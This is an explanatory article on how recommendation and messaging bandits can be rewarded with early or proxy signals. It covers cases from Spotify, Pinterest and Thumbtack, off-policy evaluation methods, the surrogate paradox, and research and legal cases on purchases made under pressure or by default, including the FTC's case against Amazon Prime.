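In a harder simulation, a new show replaced the oldest of 60 each day. Each show was gone by the time its first records were complete, so the waiting bandit did no better than the day-two bandit over 340 days. The impatient bandit had less than half the regret of either. This version is closer to marketing, where an offer may expire before anyone knows how well it worked.

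When the researchers replaced the fitted belief with an uninformative one, which treated the 60 days as unrelated, the impatient bandit lost its advantage and did about as badly as the one that waited. It still received every early result on time, but it could no longer use those results to predict later days. Its success therefore depends on new shows resembling past ones in how early listening relates to late listening. Similarly, a food-delivery app that had only ever sent gentle messages could not rely on its records to show what an early order means after a pressing message.

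### The live test

Spotify tested the forecasts on a row of suggestions on its home page, which offers each user up to 20 podcasts that they haven't heard before. The test involved hundreds of millions of users over two months. Both versions of the system ranked shows by the same formula:

score = chance that the user tries the show × expected listening days in the 60 days after trying it.

A show's score is the share of users who try it multiplied by the number of days they then play it. A show that 10% of users try and play on 3 days scores 0.30, while one that 6% try and play on 6 days scores 0.36 and ranks higher. The control version estimated listening days from complete records only, so it gave new shows a standard figure. If the second show were new and the standard figure were 3 days, it would score 0.18 and rank below the first. The new version also used incomplete records.

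| Change from the control version | Recent shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | +2.15% | −0.02% |
| First listens per time shown | nearly +30% | slightly lower |
| Listening days over 60 days, per time shown | over +50% | +7% |

For recent podcasts, most of the gain came from more people trying them, and each first listen led to roughly 15% more listening days. The system showed recent podcasts about as often as before but chose different ones and matched them to different people. Across all podcasts, users tried slightly fewer but listened more to those they tried, so a company that judged the test by first listens would have rejected the new version.

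The tested system ranked shows by their average forecast and did no deliberate exploration, because exploration was not a priority for the teams running the test. The live result is therefore good evidence for the forecasts, but the evidence for combining them with Thompson sampling comes from the simulations. The test counted only listening that began with a click on that row, so it didn't measure how much of that listening replaced other listening. After further tests, Spotify adopted the method for podcast recommendations in several parts of the app.

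### Pinterest's downstream rewards

Wang and colleagues call the later actions that they reward at Pinterest *downstream rewards*. Before choosing them, they searched the company's records for early signs of lasting use. They studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks. From what these people did on one day, they tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% were.

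The team screened about a thousand candidate signals. Shown one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, its model would correctly identify the regular user 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is modest, but the team used the model only to choose which signals to test live.

Several signals reversed when the team adjusted for how many images each person had seen. People who clicked on more images had seemed more likely to become regular users, but those who clicked on a higher share than usual of the images they were shown were less likely to. Raw click counts had mostly reflected long, shallow browsing, another instance of the free-time problem. Saving images and exploring a subject in depth remained good signs under both methods. The team also found that people return sooner after longer sessions, but describes this finding as observational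 rather than causal.

Live tests then measured whether rewarding these signals changed what people did. On the home feed, each test ran for three to four weeks on 1.5% of traffic. When the ranking model also learned to predict later downloads and screenshots, sessions with at least one meaningful action rose by 0.36%, time in the app by 0.10% and weekly active users by about 0.1%. Another reward gave double weight to images that users engaged with and that were unlike their past interests. With this reward, saves on the home feed rose by 0.42%, and the share of weekly users active in two or more areas of interest rose by 0.18%.

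So optimising for the signals that predicted return visits also slightly increased those visits. The tests are too short to show effects over many months. The team also reports no live test of a signal that the screening had rejected, such as raw clicks, so it is hard to tell how much the screening contributed.

### Forecasting use and measuring something else

Early signs can also help a company decide when to measure the real outcome. *The Surrogate Is Not the Reward* (Lee and Kosorok, 2026) proposes a bandit for outcomes that are expensive to observe. Suppose the company behind the food-delivery app wants customers to be glad they ordered, but can afford to ask only some of them. After each message, the bandit uses the early signs to determine whether the company should ask that customer. Customers are asked more often when the candidate policies would have chosen different messages, and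 when the early signs leave the answer in doubt.

The bandit records

forecast + (answer − forecast) / chance of asking

for each customer it asks, and the forecast alone for everyone else. Say the forecast is 0.7 and the app asks one customer in four. A "yes" counts as 0.7 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9, a "no" as 0.7 − 0.7 × 4 = −2.1, and a customer it doesn't ask as 0.7. If only half of these customers are really glad, the average comes to 0.5, the correct figure, although the forecast was wrong. A poor forecast makes the learning slower and noisier without changing what the bandit aims for, provided that the customers it asks reply. In simulations, regret rose when Lee and Kosorok removed either of the two reasons for asking. They have not tried the method on live customers.

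Spotify and Pinterest instead forecast how much people will use the service. With perfect forecasts, Spotify's bandit could immediately identify which podcasts people will play on the most days, but it couldn't determine whether they look forward to each episode or leave the show playing out of habit.

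## Testing a reward and a policy on past data

Before a bandit chooses messages for customers, the company has to pick the bandit's reward and decide whether the resulting policy is worth trying. Live tests are slow, and a bad policy loses orders while the test runs. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data logged under an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, Facebook's Horizon platform automatically runs a set of estimators on the logs, and the results determine which policies get a live test.

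### Weighting records by propensity

Suppose the food-delivery app wants to know what would happen if it sent everyone the pressing message. Its old policy sent that message mostly to frequent customers.

| Customers | Number | Propensity of the pressing message | Pressing messages sent | Orders after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 500 | 0.8 | 400 | 80 |
| Occasional | 500 | 0.2 | 100 | 5 |

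The 500 customers who got the pressing message placed 85 orders, a rate of 17%. That is too high an estimate of the rate if everyone got the message, because frequent customers make up half of all customers but received 80% of the pressing messages.

*Inverse propensity scoring* corrects the imbalance by dividing each reward by the propensity of the logged action:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ rᵢ π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ,

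where n is the number of records and π is the new policy. Here π is 1 for the pressing message and 0 for anything else. Each order from a frequent customer counts as 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 orders, and each order from an occasional customer counts as 1 / 0.2 = 5. The estimate is (80 × 1.25 + 5 × 5) / 1,000 = 12.5%, which is the right answer.

The method requires the old policy to have had some chance of choosing every action that the new policy might take. If the old policy had never sent occasional customers the pressing message, the estimate would be 10%, because their missing orders would count as zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the error equals the reward the new policy would earn from actions missing from the log, which is 2.5 points here.

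The recorded propensities also have to be right. Suppose the log gives the pressing message a propensity of 0.3, but a weekly cap blocks a third of those messages, so the real figure is 0.2. The estimate for that message will be a third too low. Very small propensities also make the estimate noisy. An order that follows a message with a propensity of 0.01 counts as 100 orders, so a single customer can change the result.

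Choosing every action equally often is the safest way to collect a log when the company knows nothing about its future policies or their rewards. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) proves this for the worst case and shows that the method can waste a lot of data when the company knows more. In a simulation with 10,000 items, 1,000 records from a log that concentrated on promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from one that chose every item equally often.

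If the company knows which policy it wants to test and roughly knows each action's reward rate, the best propensities for collecting the log are proportional to the new policy's probabilities multiplied by the square roots of those rates. For a policy that splits customers equally between two messages with order rates of 4% and 16%, the company should send the messages in the ratio 1 to 2 while collecting the log. This would produce 12 orders per 100 customers, compared with 10 under the policy being tested, and would give a slightly more precise estimate than running that policy. But a log designed for one policy may contain little information for testing the next.

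### The doubly robust estimator

The *direct method* fits a model that predicts the reward for each action and context, then averages its predictions for the actions that the new policy would choose. It avoids the huge weights, but any error in the model goes straight into the estimate. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, a Yahoo paper, combine the two methods. For a policy that picks one action per context, each record contributes

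r̂(x, π(x)) + I (r − r̂(x, a)) / p,

where r̂ is the model's prediction and I is 1 if the new policy would have chosen the logged action and 0 otherwise. The model supplies a first estimate for everyone, and the matching records correct it. Lee and Kosorok's bandit corrects its forecasts in the same way, using the chance of asking a customer in place of the propensity.

The doubly robust estimate is right on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right. If both are wrong, the two errors are multiplied together. Suppose the true order rate is 15%, the model predicts 19%, and the logged propensity is 0.3 when the real one is 0.2. On average, the direct method is 4 percentage points too high and inverse propensity scoring is 5 points too low, but the doubly robust estimate is only 1.3 points too high.

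The doubly robust estimate also reduces noise, by an amount that depends on the reward. When Dudík and colleagues estimated the average number of visits to a Yahoo site from an unrepresentative sample, its error was on average 13.6% smaller than that of inverse propensity scoring. For a yes-or-no reward such as an order, most of the noise comes from whether each customer happens to order, which no model of average rates can predict. With an order rate of 15% and a propensity of 0.3, even a perfect model would cut the margin of error by only about 6%.

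### Replaying the log

These estimators score a fixed policy, while a bandit changes its policy as it learns. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, analyse the replay method they had used to test LinUCB. The bandit goes through a log of randomly chosen actions and learns only from the records in which it picks the logged action. The program discards the rest, so with K equally likely actions it keeps about one record in K.

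Li and colleagues, all at Yahoo, proved that the surviving records have the same distribution as records from a live run, provided that visitors arrive independently from a population that doesn't change. They then compared replay with a live system on Yahoo's front page, using about 40 million randomised visits from November 2009. The click rates from replay closely matched the live ones, both for individual articles and for each day.

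This match required counting repeated views of an article by the same person as one view. Visitors to the live system kept seeing the current best article, while visitors in the random log usually saw a different one each time. The problem is much worse with daily messages. If an app picks among five messages at random, only about one customer in ten million will get the pressing message ten days in a row. A random log therefore contains almost no evidence about how people respond to repeated pressing messages over many days.

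Replay also gives the bandit less time to learn. In *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques*, Nicol, Mary and Preux (2014) point out that discarding records makes time run K times faster than in reality, where K is the number of messages. Suppose an offer lasts ten days, with 10,000 sends a day and five messages. A live bandit would learn from 100,000 sends, but a replayed one from only about 20,000. A longer log doesn't help because the later records belong to other offers. Replay therefore favours simple algorithms that learn fast over better ones that learn slowly. To correct this, Nicol and colleagues build a log K times as long by drawing records repeatedly from the original and adding a little random noise to each context.

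### A proxy that points the wrong way

If the logged reward is a proxy, even an accurate estimate of each policy's reward can favour a policy that lowers the target outcome. VanderWeele (2013), in *Surrogate measures and consistent surrogates*, discusses this problem, known as the surrogate paradox, in medicine. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes a drug that reduced irregular heartbeats. Patients with fewer irregular heartbeats were less likely to die of heart disease, and the drug was approved, but later trials found that it increased cardiac deaths.

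The same thing can happen with messages, as the invented figures below show. The proxy is a same-day visit to the app, and the target outcome is an order within 30 days. The app sends each message to 100 similar customers.

| Message | Visited and ordered | Visited only | Ordered only | Neither | Total visitors | Total who ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 27 | 3 | 3 | 67 | 30 | 30 |
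| Teasing | 19 | 21 | 1 | 59 | 40 | 20 |
| Pressing | 10 | 40 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| All | 56 | 64 | 4 | 176 | 120 | 60 |

Of the 120 customers who visited, 47% ordered, compared with 2% of the 180 who didn't. The relationship is reversed across messages, and the pressing message gets the most visits but the fewest orders. Customers who are keen to order tend to visit, but the pressing message also brings in many who aren't keen. A bandit rewarded for visits would choose that message and get 10 orders per 100 customers, compared with 20 if it chose messages at random.

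Lee and colleagues at Thumbtack built a similar test with simulated customers. The five messages had true conversion rates from 10% to 30%. The proxy was each customer's outcome plus noise and a bonus that was largest for the worst message. The rank correlation between the proxy and the outcome was +0.77 across customers and −1.0 across messages. A policy that maximised the proxy chose the worst message, so its conversion rate was 50% lower than that of random choice and 67% lower than that of the best message.

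The paradox can also arise by accident. Lee and colleagues took a public dataset of plots of forest, where the action is a guess at one of seven types of tree cover and the target outcome is a correct guess. The proxy was a model's confidence in each guess. Data scientists often give rare types extra weight when training such a model. As Lee and colleagues increased this weight, the policy that followed the proxy went from 50% better than always guessing the most common type to 83% worse. At a middle setting it was 27% worse, even though the correlation was still positive both across plots (+0.32) and across actions (+0.21). So a positive correlation across actions doesn't prove that a proxy is safe, though a clearly negative one is a good reason to reject it.

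The correlations can't explain why a proxy fails. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that VanderWeele proposed for judging the risk in advance:

- Could the action harm the target outcome directly, without affecting the proxy? A pressing message might lower trust in the company, for example.
- Could a hidden cause explain why the proxy and the outcome go together?
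- Could the action change the proxy in different people from those whose outcome depends on it?

*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (2023) describes how a change to a streaming service can raise total viewing but lower retention. The change may greatly increase viewing among subscribers who were never going to leave, while slightly reducing it among those who were close to cancelling.

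Five messages provide only five points for a correlation. A company with hundreds of past experiments can instead compare each experiment's effect on the proxy with its effect on the target outcome. But the same customers supply both figures. If the group that gets a new message happens to include more hungry people, its visits and orders will both be higher even if the message does nothing. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, all then at Netflix, 2024) shows that this shared error can badly distort the comparison when real effects are small. Adding more experiments of the same size doesn't remove the distortion.

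In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) avoids the shared error by randomly splitting each experiment's customers into halves, then measuring the proxy in one half and the target outcome in the other. Provenzano, who works for the fashion retailer Zalando, applied this check to 262 of its experiments and 69 candidate proxies. The proxies with the most shared error tended to track the target outcome best, with a rank correlation of 0.65, so subtracting the error could make the choice of proxy worse. In simulations based on Zalando's data, the most aggressive correction ranked two proxies correctly 64% of the time, compared with 82% without correction. A few experiments also dominated the comparison, so for a typical proxy the 262 experiments provided only about as much information as ten.

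### Narrow intervals around wrong values

Lee and colleagues found that the estimate with the narrowest interval can be the least accurate. They tested several estimators on a public sample of about 10,000 recommendations from ZOZOTOWN. The policy they were evaluating had also run live, with a click rate of 0.420%. The direct method gave an interval from 0.438% to 0.474%, which excludes the live rate. The intervals from inverse propensity scoring and the doubly robust estimator included the live rate but were about 20 times as wide.

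The direct method's interval is narrow because it reflects how much the predictions vary between customers but not the possibility that the model is wrong. In simulations, the method's error did not shrink as the data grew. The wide intervals reflect the uncertainty better, but they may be too wide to be useful. With five equally likely messages, a policy that picks one message per customer matches only about 2,000 of 10,000 records. At an order rate of 15%, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the log isn't enough to reliably distinguish this policy from one with an order rate of 16%.

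### Rewards that tie on paper

A reward can lead to the right policy and still be a poor choice because it arrives too rarely. Lee and colleagues simulated two rewards that both favoured the best message for each customer. The bandit observed one after every message and the other after only 10% of messages. Training a policy on the whole log led to the best policy with either reward, so a single offline estimate rated them equally, but when they replayed the log step by step, the frequent reward was up to 50 percentage points ahead early on.

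The single estimate measures how well the bandit performs once it has all the data, not how long it takes to learn. If the app sends 1,000 messages a day and the bandit needs 5,000 observed rewards, collecting them takes 5 days with the frequent reward and 50 days with the rare one. The same difference in speed appeared in the forest data and in simulated data from a public toolkit.

This comparison isolates the effect of frequency because both rewards have the same best policy. In practice, the more frequent signal is often a worse proxy. Same-day visits are much more common than purchases, but in the example above, rewarding them would only make the bandit settle on the pressing message sooner. Lee and colleagues therefore check the direction of a reward before its frequency.

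### Personalisation or a spread of bets

A policy that chooses a message for each customer can beat a single message sent to everyone even when customers' preferences don't differ. Suppose five messages have order rates of 17%, 18.5%, 20%, 21.5% and 23% for every kind of customer. By chance, the 18.5% message does best in the first weeks, so the company picks it as its single message. A contextual bandit finds apparent patterns in the same data and divides customers equally among the 18.5%, 21.5% and 23% messages. Its average order rate is 21%, about 14% higher than the single message's.

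The gain comes entirely from not sending everyone the same wrong message. If the company shuffled the bandit's choices among customers at random, the order rate would still be 21%. Sending everyone the message with a 23% order rate would be better, and a simple bandit without context could find that message.

Lee and colleagues ran 100 simulations with these five rates. The contextual policy beat random choice by 11.6%, although matching messages to customers had no benefit. In 31% of the runs, the message that looked best in the earlier data did not look best in the later data.

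One check is to estimate how much the best possible matching of messages to customers would gain over sending everyone the best single message. A doubly robust estimate of this gain was close to zero when there was nothing to personalise and large when there was. The direct method overestimated the gain, putting it as high as 32% with 20 messages and no real differences between customers.

### What happened at Thumbtack

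Thumbtack's own data came from a test of five push notifications, in which the bandit's reward was a same-day signal and the target outcome was a conversion within 30 days. Users with higher rewards tended to convert more, but across the messages the correlation between reward and conversions was about −0.8, so the bandit was favouring the messages that converted worst. When the team measured the signal over a longer period, this correlation became positive.

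With only five messages, this is a warning sign and not a statistically powerful test. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.8 or lower would occur about 7% of the time. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and present the case as an illustration. None of the candidate rewards they tested offline produced a policy significantly better than the existing one. Of the policy types, only the contextual one beat random choice, but the estimated gain from matching messages to users was about zero. Their main recommendation was to drop the same-day reward.

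Thumbtack then used its chosen reward in a new live test, again with five messages. LinUCB chose which message to send in most cases, and 10% of sends were random. The test found no detectable effect for the business as a whole. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the messages, which performed almost identically in the segment that produced most conversions, with differences no larger than chance would produce. No reward can help a bandit choose among equally good options. In the one segment where the messages did differ, the bandit's choices did 43% better than random assignment, though the team calls this finding exploratory.

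That explanation is plausible, but the test couldn't show whether the new reward was better than the old one. That would require assigning some users to a bandit trained on the old reward and others to a bandit trained on the new one, which Lee and colleagues name as the next experiment. They also report that a one-day reward would have promoted messages that ranked from the middle to the bottom after 25 days. This supports their earlier warning only weakly, because the order of nearly identical messages is mostly chance.

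### What needs a live test

Scoring two policies on the same past data can be a more reliable way to choose between them than a live test. In *A More Accurate Algorithm Comparison through A/B Testing using Offline Evaluation Methods*, Konishi, Ushiku and Saito (2026) simulated a choice between two similar policies. The live test picked the worse policy in 27% of trials, compared with 9% when they scored both policies on the same log. In a live test, one policy can get a more favourable group of customers by chance. Policies scored on the same log share most of this chance variation, so it largely cancels out when they are compared. The paper's own method brings some of this advantage to live tests and needed half as much data for the same error rate.

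The company can use a randomised log to rule out a policy that is clearly worse than the current one, detect a reward that ranks messages in the wrong order, and show that there is little to gain from personalisation. If the target outcomes in the log are complete, the company can also score a policy on them instead of on the proxy.

But the log records how customers behaved under the old policy. Only a live test can show whether they tire of the new one, whether they have changed since the company collected the data, and how fast the bandit learns when its rewards arrive late. Lee and colleagues estimate the length of such a test by adding the reward delay, the time needed to enrol enough customers, and the time the target outcome takes to mature. With a seven-day reward, two weeks of enrolment and a 30-day outcome, the first full result arrives after 51 days. More traffic lets the company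 detect smaller effects, but the outcome still takes 30 days to mature.

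## Purchases made from preference and purchases made from acquiescence

Every correction for late or misleading signals needs a target outcome, and sellers usually use purchases. This relies on what economists call *revealed preference*, the idea that what people choose shows what they want. Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study demand without having to know what buyers were thinking.

### What a purchase is supposed to show

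The case for trusting purchases is strong. A customer who buys a yearly membership gives up money she could have spent on something else, whereas one who tells a survey that she would love a membership risks nothing and may just be saying what she thinks the company wants to hear. The customer also has information that the app lacks, such as her budget and how much she hates cooking. A company that gives her purchases less weight because it thinks it knows better is replacing her judgement with its own.

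Getting from "she bought it" to "she wanted it" takes four premises:

1. She noticed that she was making a choice.
2. She could refuse at little cost.
3. She understood the terms.
4. She chose according to what she values.

The first premise fails whenever a payment goes through without a decision. A free trial may become a paid membership unless the customer cancels, and she may then pay for months without thinking about it. In its *Amended Complaint* (2023) against Amazon, the US Federal Trade Commission calls this a *negative option*, meaning that the seller treats the customer's silence as consent to the charge.

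Refusing can also be unpleasant. The offer may come back every evening, or the button for declining may make the customer feel foolish. According to the FTC, the link for declining Amazon's Prime membership at one time read "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping". The FTC's complaint also alleges that on phones Amazon often put the price and the automatic renewal terms at the very bottom of the page, where customers had to scroll to see them.

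The fourth premise fails when a customer buys a membership to make the messages stop. Her purchase reveals that she preferred buying to another week of messages, so a defender of revealed preference can rightly say that it revealed a preference. But the company created the hassle she was avoiding, and her purchase doesn't show whether she would rather have the membership or her money.

Hassle and automatic renewal both push customers towards buying, so the errors they cause don't average out. Random errors wouldn't matter much, because customers who bought things they didn't want would roughly balance those who missed things they did. A bandit rewarded for purchases tries many messages and keeps the ones that sell most, whether they sell by informing people or by wearing them down.

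### Giving in

An *acquiescent purchase* is one that a customer makes by giving in to pressure, repetition, a default or the effort of refusing, without wanting the product on its terms. A little notation makes this more exact. Let v be what the product is worth to her minus its price, and let s be what it costs her to refuse, in money, time or discomfort. She buys if

v > −s.

Let v be a product's value to a customer minus its price, and let s be the burden of refusing it, measured in dollars. If v is above zero, she wants the product. If v is below zero but above −s, she buys only because refusing would be worse. For example, a $60 membership that would save her $57 has a v of −$3. She refuses it when the message is gentle and s is 50 cents, but buys it when the message is pressing and s is $4. In this model, raising s can add acquiescent purchases but never loses a sale, so keeping s low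 does not increase a learner's sales count unless customers leave.

Several other kinds of purchase look similar:

- An impulse buyer wants the product when she buys it, though she may regret it the next day.
- A habitual buyer doesn't think about her usual Friday noodles, but she would still order them if refusing took no effort at all.
- A customer who buys by mistake doesn't know what she is buying, or that she is buying anything.
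- A persuaded customer has learned something true that raises v, for example that delivery fees cost her $90 last year.

A useful test is whether the customer would still have bought if saying no had been as easy as saying yes. Impulse buyers, habitual buyers and persuaded customers would have. A mistaken buyer might not have, but her problem was a lack of information. Someone who wanted the membership all along passes the test even if the message made no difference, because the test doesn't measure whether the customer would have bought without any message.

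Some purchases are hard to classify. Suppose a customer ignores two reminders about the membership and joins after the third. Six months later it has saved her $80 and she is glad she joined. If the third reminder came at a good moment for something she had been meaning to do, she bought from preference and the reminder helped her. If she joined to stop the reminders, she bought from acquiescence, even though it turned out well, because the definition concerns why she bought. Her later gladness suggests that the purchase did her little harm, but it is weaker evidence about her motive, since people can come to like things they were pushed into.

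Purchases made under a countdown are also hard to classify. If free delivery really ends in 20 minutes, the deadline is one of the terms, and a customer who hurries because of it may want the meal on those terms. If the offer returns every evening, she has bought on false information, which is closer to a mistake. If she also bought because the countdown made her anxious, the purchase is partly a mistake and partly acquiescence.

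Forgotten subscriptions are also a borderline case. A customer who knows about her membership but keeps putting off the cancellation is giving in to the effort of cancelling. A customer who has forgotten her membership doesn't feel she is giving in to anything, but it still renews by default each month, so the definition of acquiescence covers her too.

### Thirty extra purchases

Suppose the food-delivery app offers its yearly membership to two groups of 1,000 similar customers, using a gentle message for one group and a pressing message for the other. Buyers can return it within two weeks for a full refund. Of the buyers who wanted the membership, 5% return it, compared with 40% of those who gave in.

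| Per 1,000 customers | Gentle message | Pressing message |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted purchases | 55 | 55 |
| Acquiescent purchases | 5 | 35 |
| All purchases | 60 | 90 |
| Returns | 4.75 | 16.75 |
| Return rate | 7.9% | 18.6% |
| Purchases kept | 55.25 | 73.25 |

The app has data for only the last four rows. The purchase counts alone are consistent with any split between preference and acquiescence, because the pressing message could just as well have reached 30 more people who wanted a membership.

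The returns can reveal it. If a share q of the purchases is acquiescent, the return rate is

0.05 (1 − q) + 0.40 q = 0.05 + 0.35 q.

A return rate of 18.6% gives a q of 39%, or 35 of the 90 purchases, and a return rate of 7.9% gives a q of 8%, or 5 of the 60.

The calculation requires the 5% and the 40%, but the app's log contains neither. The log provides only two return rates, which aren't enough to determine four unknown numbers. The 40% is especially doubtful, because someone who gave in to avoid an effort may also avoid the effort of getting a refund. If only 20% of acquiescent buyers return the membership, the return rate for the pressing message is 10.8%. A calculation that still used 40% would then give 15 acquiescent purchases instead of 35. To learn the true rates, the company could ask a sample of buyers in confidence whether they had wanted the membership, then see how many in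 each group return it, but purchases were supposed to replace this kind of survey.

The estimate is also noisy. With 90 purchases, the margin of error on the return rate is about 8 percentage points, and dividing by 0.35 to estimate the acquiescent share widens it to about 23 points.

Finding the split doesn't by itself change what the bandit does. A reward that counts only purchases that customers keep is still higher for the pressing message, by 18 per 1,000, because 60% of the people who gave in never ask for their money back. To reverse the ranking, the reward has to subtract a penalty, c, for each acquiescent purchase. If every purchase adds 1, the totals are 60 − 5c for the gentle message and 90 − 35c for the pressing one. These are equal when c is 1, because acquiescent purchases then add nothing and each message has 55 wanted ones. The gentle message scores higher only if c is above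 1, so the company has to regard selling an unwanted membership as worse than selling nothing.

The app can't apply that penalty directly, because it doesn't know which customers gave in, but it can penalise returns. A penalty equal to the reward for one purchase only cancels the sale. The ranking reverses once the penalty for each return exceeds the reward for 2.5 purchases. But with a penalty that large, anything that makes refunds harder to get increases the total reward.

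A company that cares only about this year's revenue may see nothing to correct, because the 18 extra memberships are real income. The argument for giving them up depends on what the company owes its customers or what it expects to lose later.

### Donors who would rather not have been asked

Some of the best evidence that people pay to avoid saying no comes from charitable fundraising. *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving* (DellaVigna, List and Malmendier, 2012) reports an experiment in which solicitors visited 7,668 households near Chicago to raise money for a local children's hospital or an out-of-state hurricane research centre. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, giving the hour of the visit. A third group got the same flyer with a box to tick if they didn't want to be disturbed.

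If warned of a visit, people who enjoy giving should make sure they are at home, while those who give because they can't bear to refuse should avoid being asked. The plain flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by about a tenth, from 41%, but didn't change the share that gave, perhaps because keen donors stayed in while reluctant ones went out. The flyer with the tick-box reduced the share that opened the door by about a quarter, and giving fell by 28% for the hospital and about 40% for the research centre. Almost all of the fall in giving was in gifts of $10 or less.

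Another explanation is that people wanted to give but disliked doorstep conversations. In that case, some of those who avoided the visit should have given by post or online, but only one household in the whole study did. The flyer might also have made the charities look worse, but this wouldn't easily explain why larger gifts did not decline.

DellaVigna and colleagues then fitted a model in which a person who gives nothing at the door suffers a loss of utility, much like the s above. To express that loss in dollars, they used separate experiments that offered households different sums to answer a survey. They estimated that saying no was as bad for people as losing $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre, and that half of all donors would have preferred to avoid the visit. A visit for the hospital left the average household the equivalent of $1.10 worse off and raised 24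 cents after costs.

The fall in giving is less certain than the fall in opened doors. For both charities together it was 2.0 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.8, and for the hospital alone it wasn't statistically significant. The hospital's raw figures show slightly more giving with the tick-box, and the fall appears only after an adjustment for who knocked, where and when. That adjustment is needed because the researchers didn't run every version on every day.

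An app notification also puts much less pressure on people than a stranger on the doorstep. The researchers' 2012 post for Oxford University Press says they expect their results to extend to telephone appeals and charity banquets, but less so to requests by mail. A notification is closer to mail, although it can be repeated every day.

### Screens that make refusing difficult

Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested pressure that comes from a screen rather than a person. *Dark patterns* are screen designs whose makers knowingly confuse users, manipulate them or make it hard for them to express what they want. The researchers offered survey participants an identity theft protection plan. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers took no payments and told everyone the truth at the end (University of Chicago Law School, *Dark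 Patterns*).

In slides by Strahilevitz (2022) for California's privacy regulator, 11% of people accepted a plain offer, compared with 26% when it used mild dark patterns and 42% when it used aggressive ones. Counting people who abandoned the survey as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25% and 37%, which implies that roughly one person in eight abandoned the aggressive version.

If the 11% are the people who wanted the plan, about 70% of those who accepted it under the aggressive design did not want it. That 70% includes people who bought by mistake as well as people who acquiesced, since CBS News reports that many of the buyers didn't realise they had bought anything. The researchers also asked participants how free they had felt to refuse, which is close to a direct question about acquiescence.

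The aggressive screens made people who declined angrier, but those who signed up weren't noticeably annoyed. A company that watches for complaints would therefore hear mostly from customers who had resisted, and subtracting complaints from the reward would do little about those who gave in. The experiment couldn't test whether real buyers would feel differently once the charge appeared on their bank statement.

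### Subscriptions that renew themselves

*Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of payment cards to observe what happens when subscriptions stop renewing by default. When a card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to give each subscription service the new card's details, so a renewal that would have been automatic now requires a decision.

They followed 635,021 subscriptions to ten large American services, all on cards that the bank replaced 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up. A service lost 2% of its original subscribers in an ordinary month and 8% in each of the two months around a replacement. Spending on groceries and petrol soon returned to its old level on the new card, so people hadn't stopped using it, which makes it less likely that they had just moved their subscriptions to another card.

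The researchers used this drop to estimate revenue, with a model in which a subscription's value to its owner drifts from month to month. A subscriber cancels only if the value is below the price and she is paying attention, and in most months she isn't. On average, subscribers had an 18% chance of making an active decision in a given month, or about one decision every five or six months. For the service with the least attentive subscribers, the chance was below 5%.

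Inattention raised revenue by an average of 87% compared with fully attentive subscribers, ranging from 14% to 230% across the ten services. For the service with the largest increase, the average subscription lasted 14.2 months, while attentive subscribers would have kept it for 3.9. A second model assumes that subscribers are always attentive but find cancelling a nuisance. They stay as long as v is above −s, the same condition as for the pressed customer. In this model, the average gain in revenue is 120%. Both models fit the data about equally well. Einav and colleagues think inattention is the larger cause but call their evidence circumstantial.

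Some people who dropped out when their card was replaced were willing subscribers who found entering new details a nuisance. Across the data, about 20% of accounts that lapsed for two months or more later resumed. The revenue figures are also calculated for a fixed group of original subscribers. A field experiment by Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain with a European newspaper found that fewer people signed up when the subscription renewed automatically, so some customers foresee their own inertia and don't subscribe.

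These results complicate the usual advice to give a bandit a longer-term reward. When payments renew automatically, a longer-term reward counts more months that nobody decided to pay for. Over a year, an offer that signs people up for a trial they then forget could score higher than one that attracts fewer but keener members. The company could instead count only the payments that follow an active decision. In the inattention model, asking subscribers to choose again every six months removed 45% of the extra revenue, so a reward based on such choices would still include some payments made through inertia.

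### Amazon Prime

The case against Amazon involves the same problem in a business that, according to the FTC, took in $25 billion a year in subscription fees. The complaint alleges that Amazon judged the unit running Prime by its number of subscribers, and that executives knew many people had joined without realising it. An internal memo called clearer sign-up pages the wrong approach because of the "shock" to business performance. At a 2019 meeting, one executive allegedly told staff to fix the problem only if subscriber numbers held up. GALA's *A Prime Example of Dark Patterns* quotes the complaint's description of a cancellation process with four pages, six clicks and fifteen options, compared with one or two clicks to sign up.

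Amazon had estimated how many subscribers did not know they had subscribed. That estimate would nearly supply the number missing from the membership example, but it is redacted in the public complaint.

Amazon disputed these allegations. In its trial brief, quoted in PBS's *A jury will look at whether Amazon tricked customers into joining Prime*, the company argued that a small percentage of confused customers doesn't prove a violation. Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025) explains that the judge had ruled against Amazon on several points before the trial. Among other things, the judge found that Amazon took billing details before disclosing Prime's terms, and rejected its objection that the law was too vague. The two sides settled on the fourth day of the trial, in September 2025, so no jury decided how many people had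 joined unknowingly. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. It neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Willkie, 2025). The FTC estimates that unwanted sign-ups and obstructed cancellations affected 35 million people. In the terms used here, the unwanted sign-ups were mostly mistakes, while customers who gave up trying to cancel were acquiescing.

The settlement also requires a clear button for declining Prime and a way to cancel that is as simple as joining, both of which lower s in the model.

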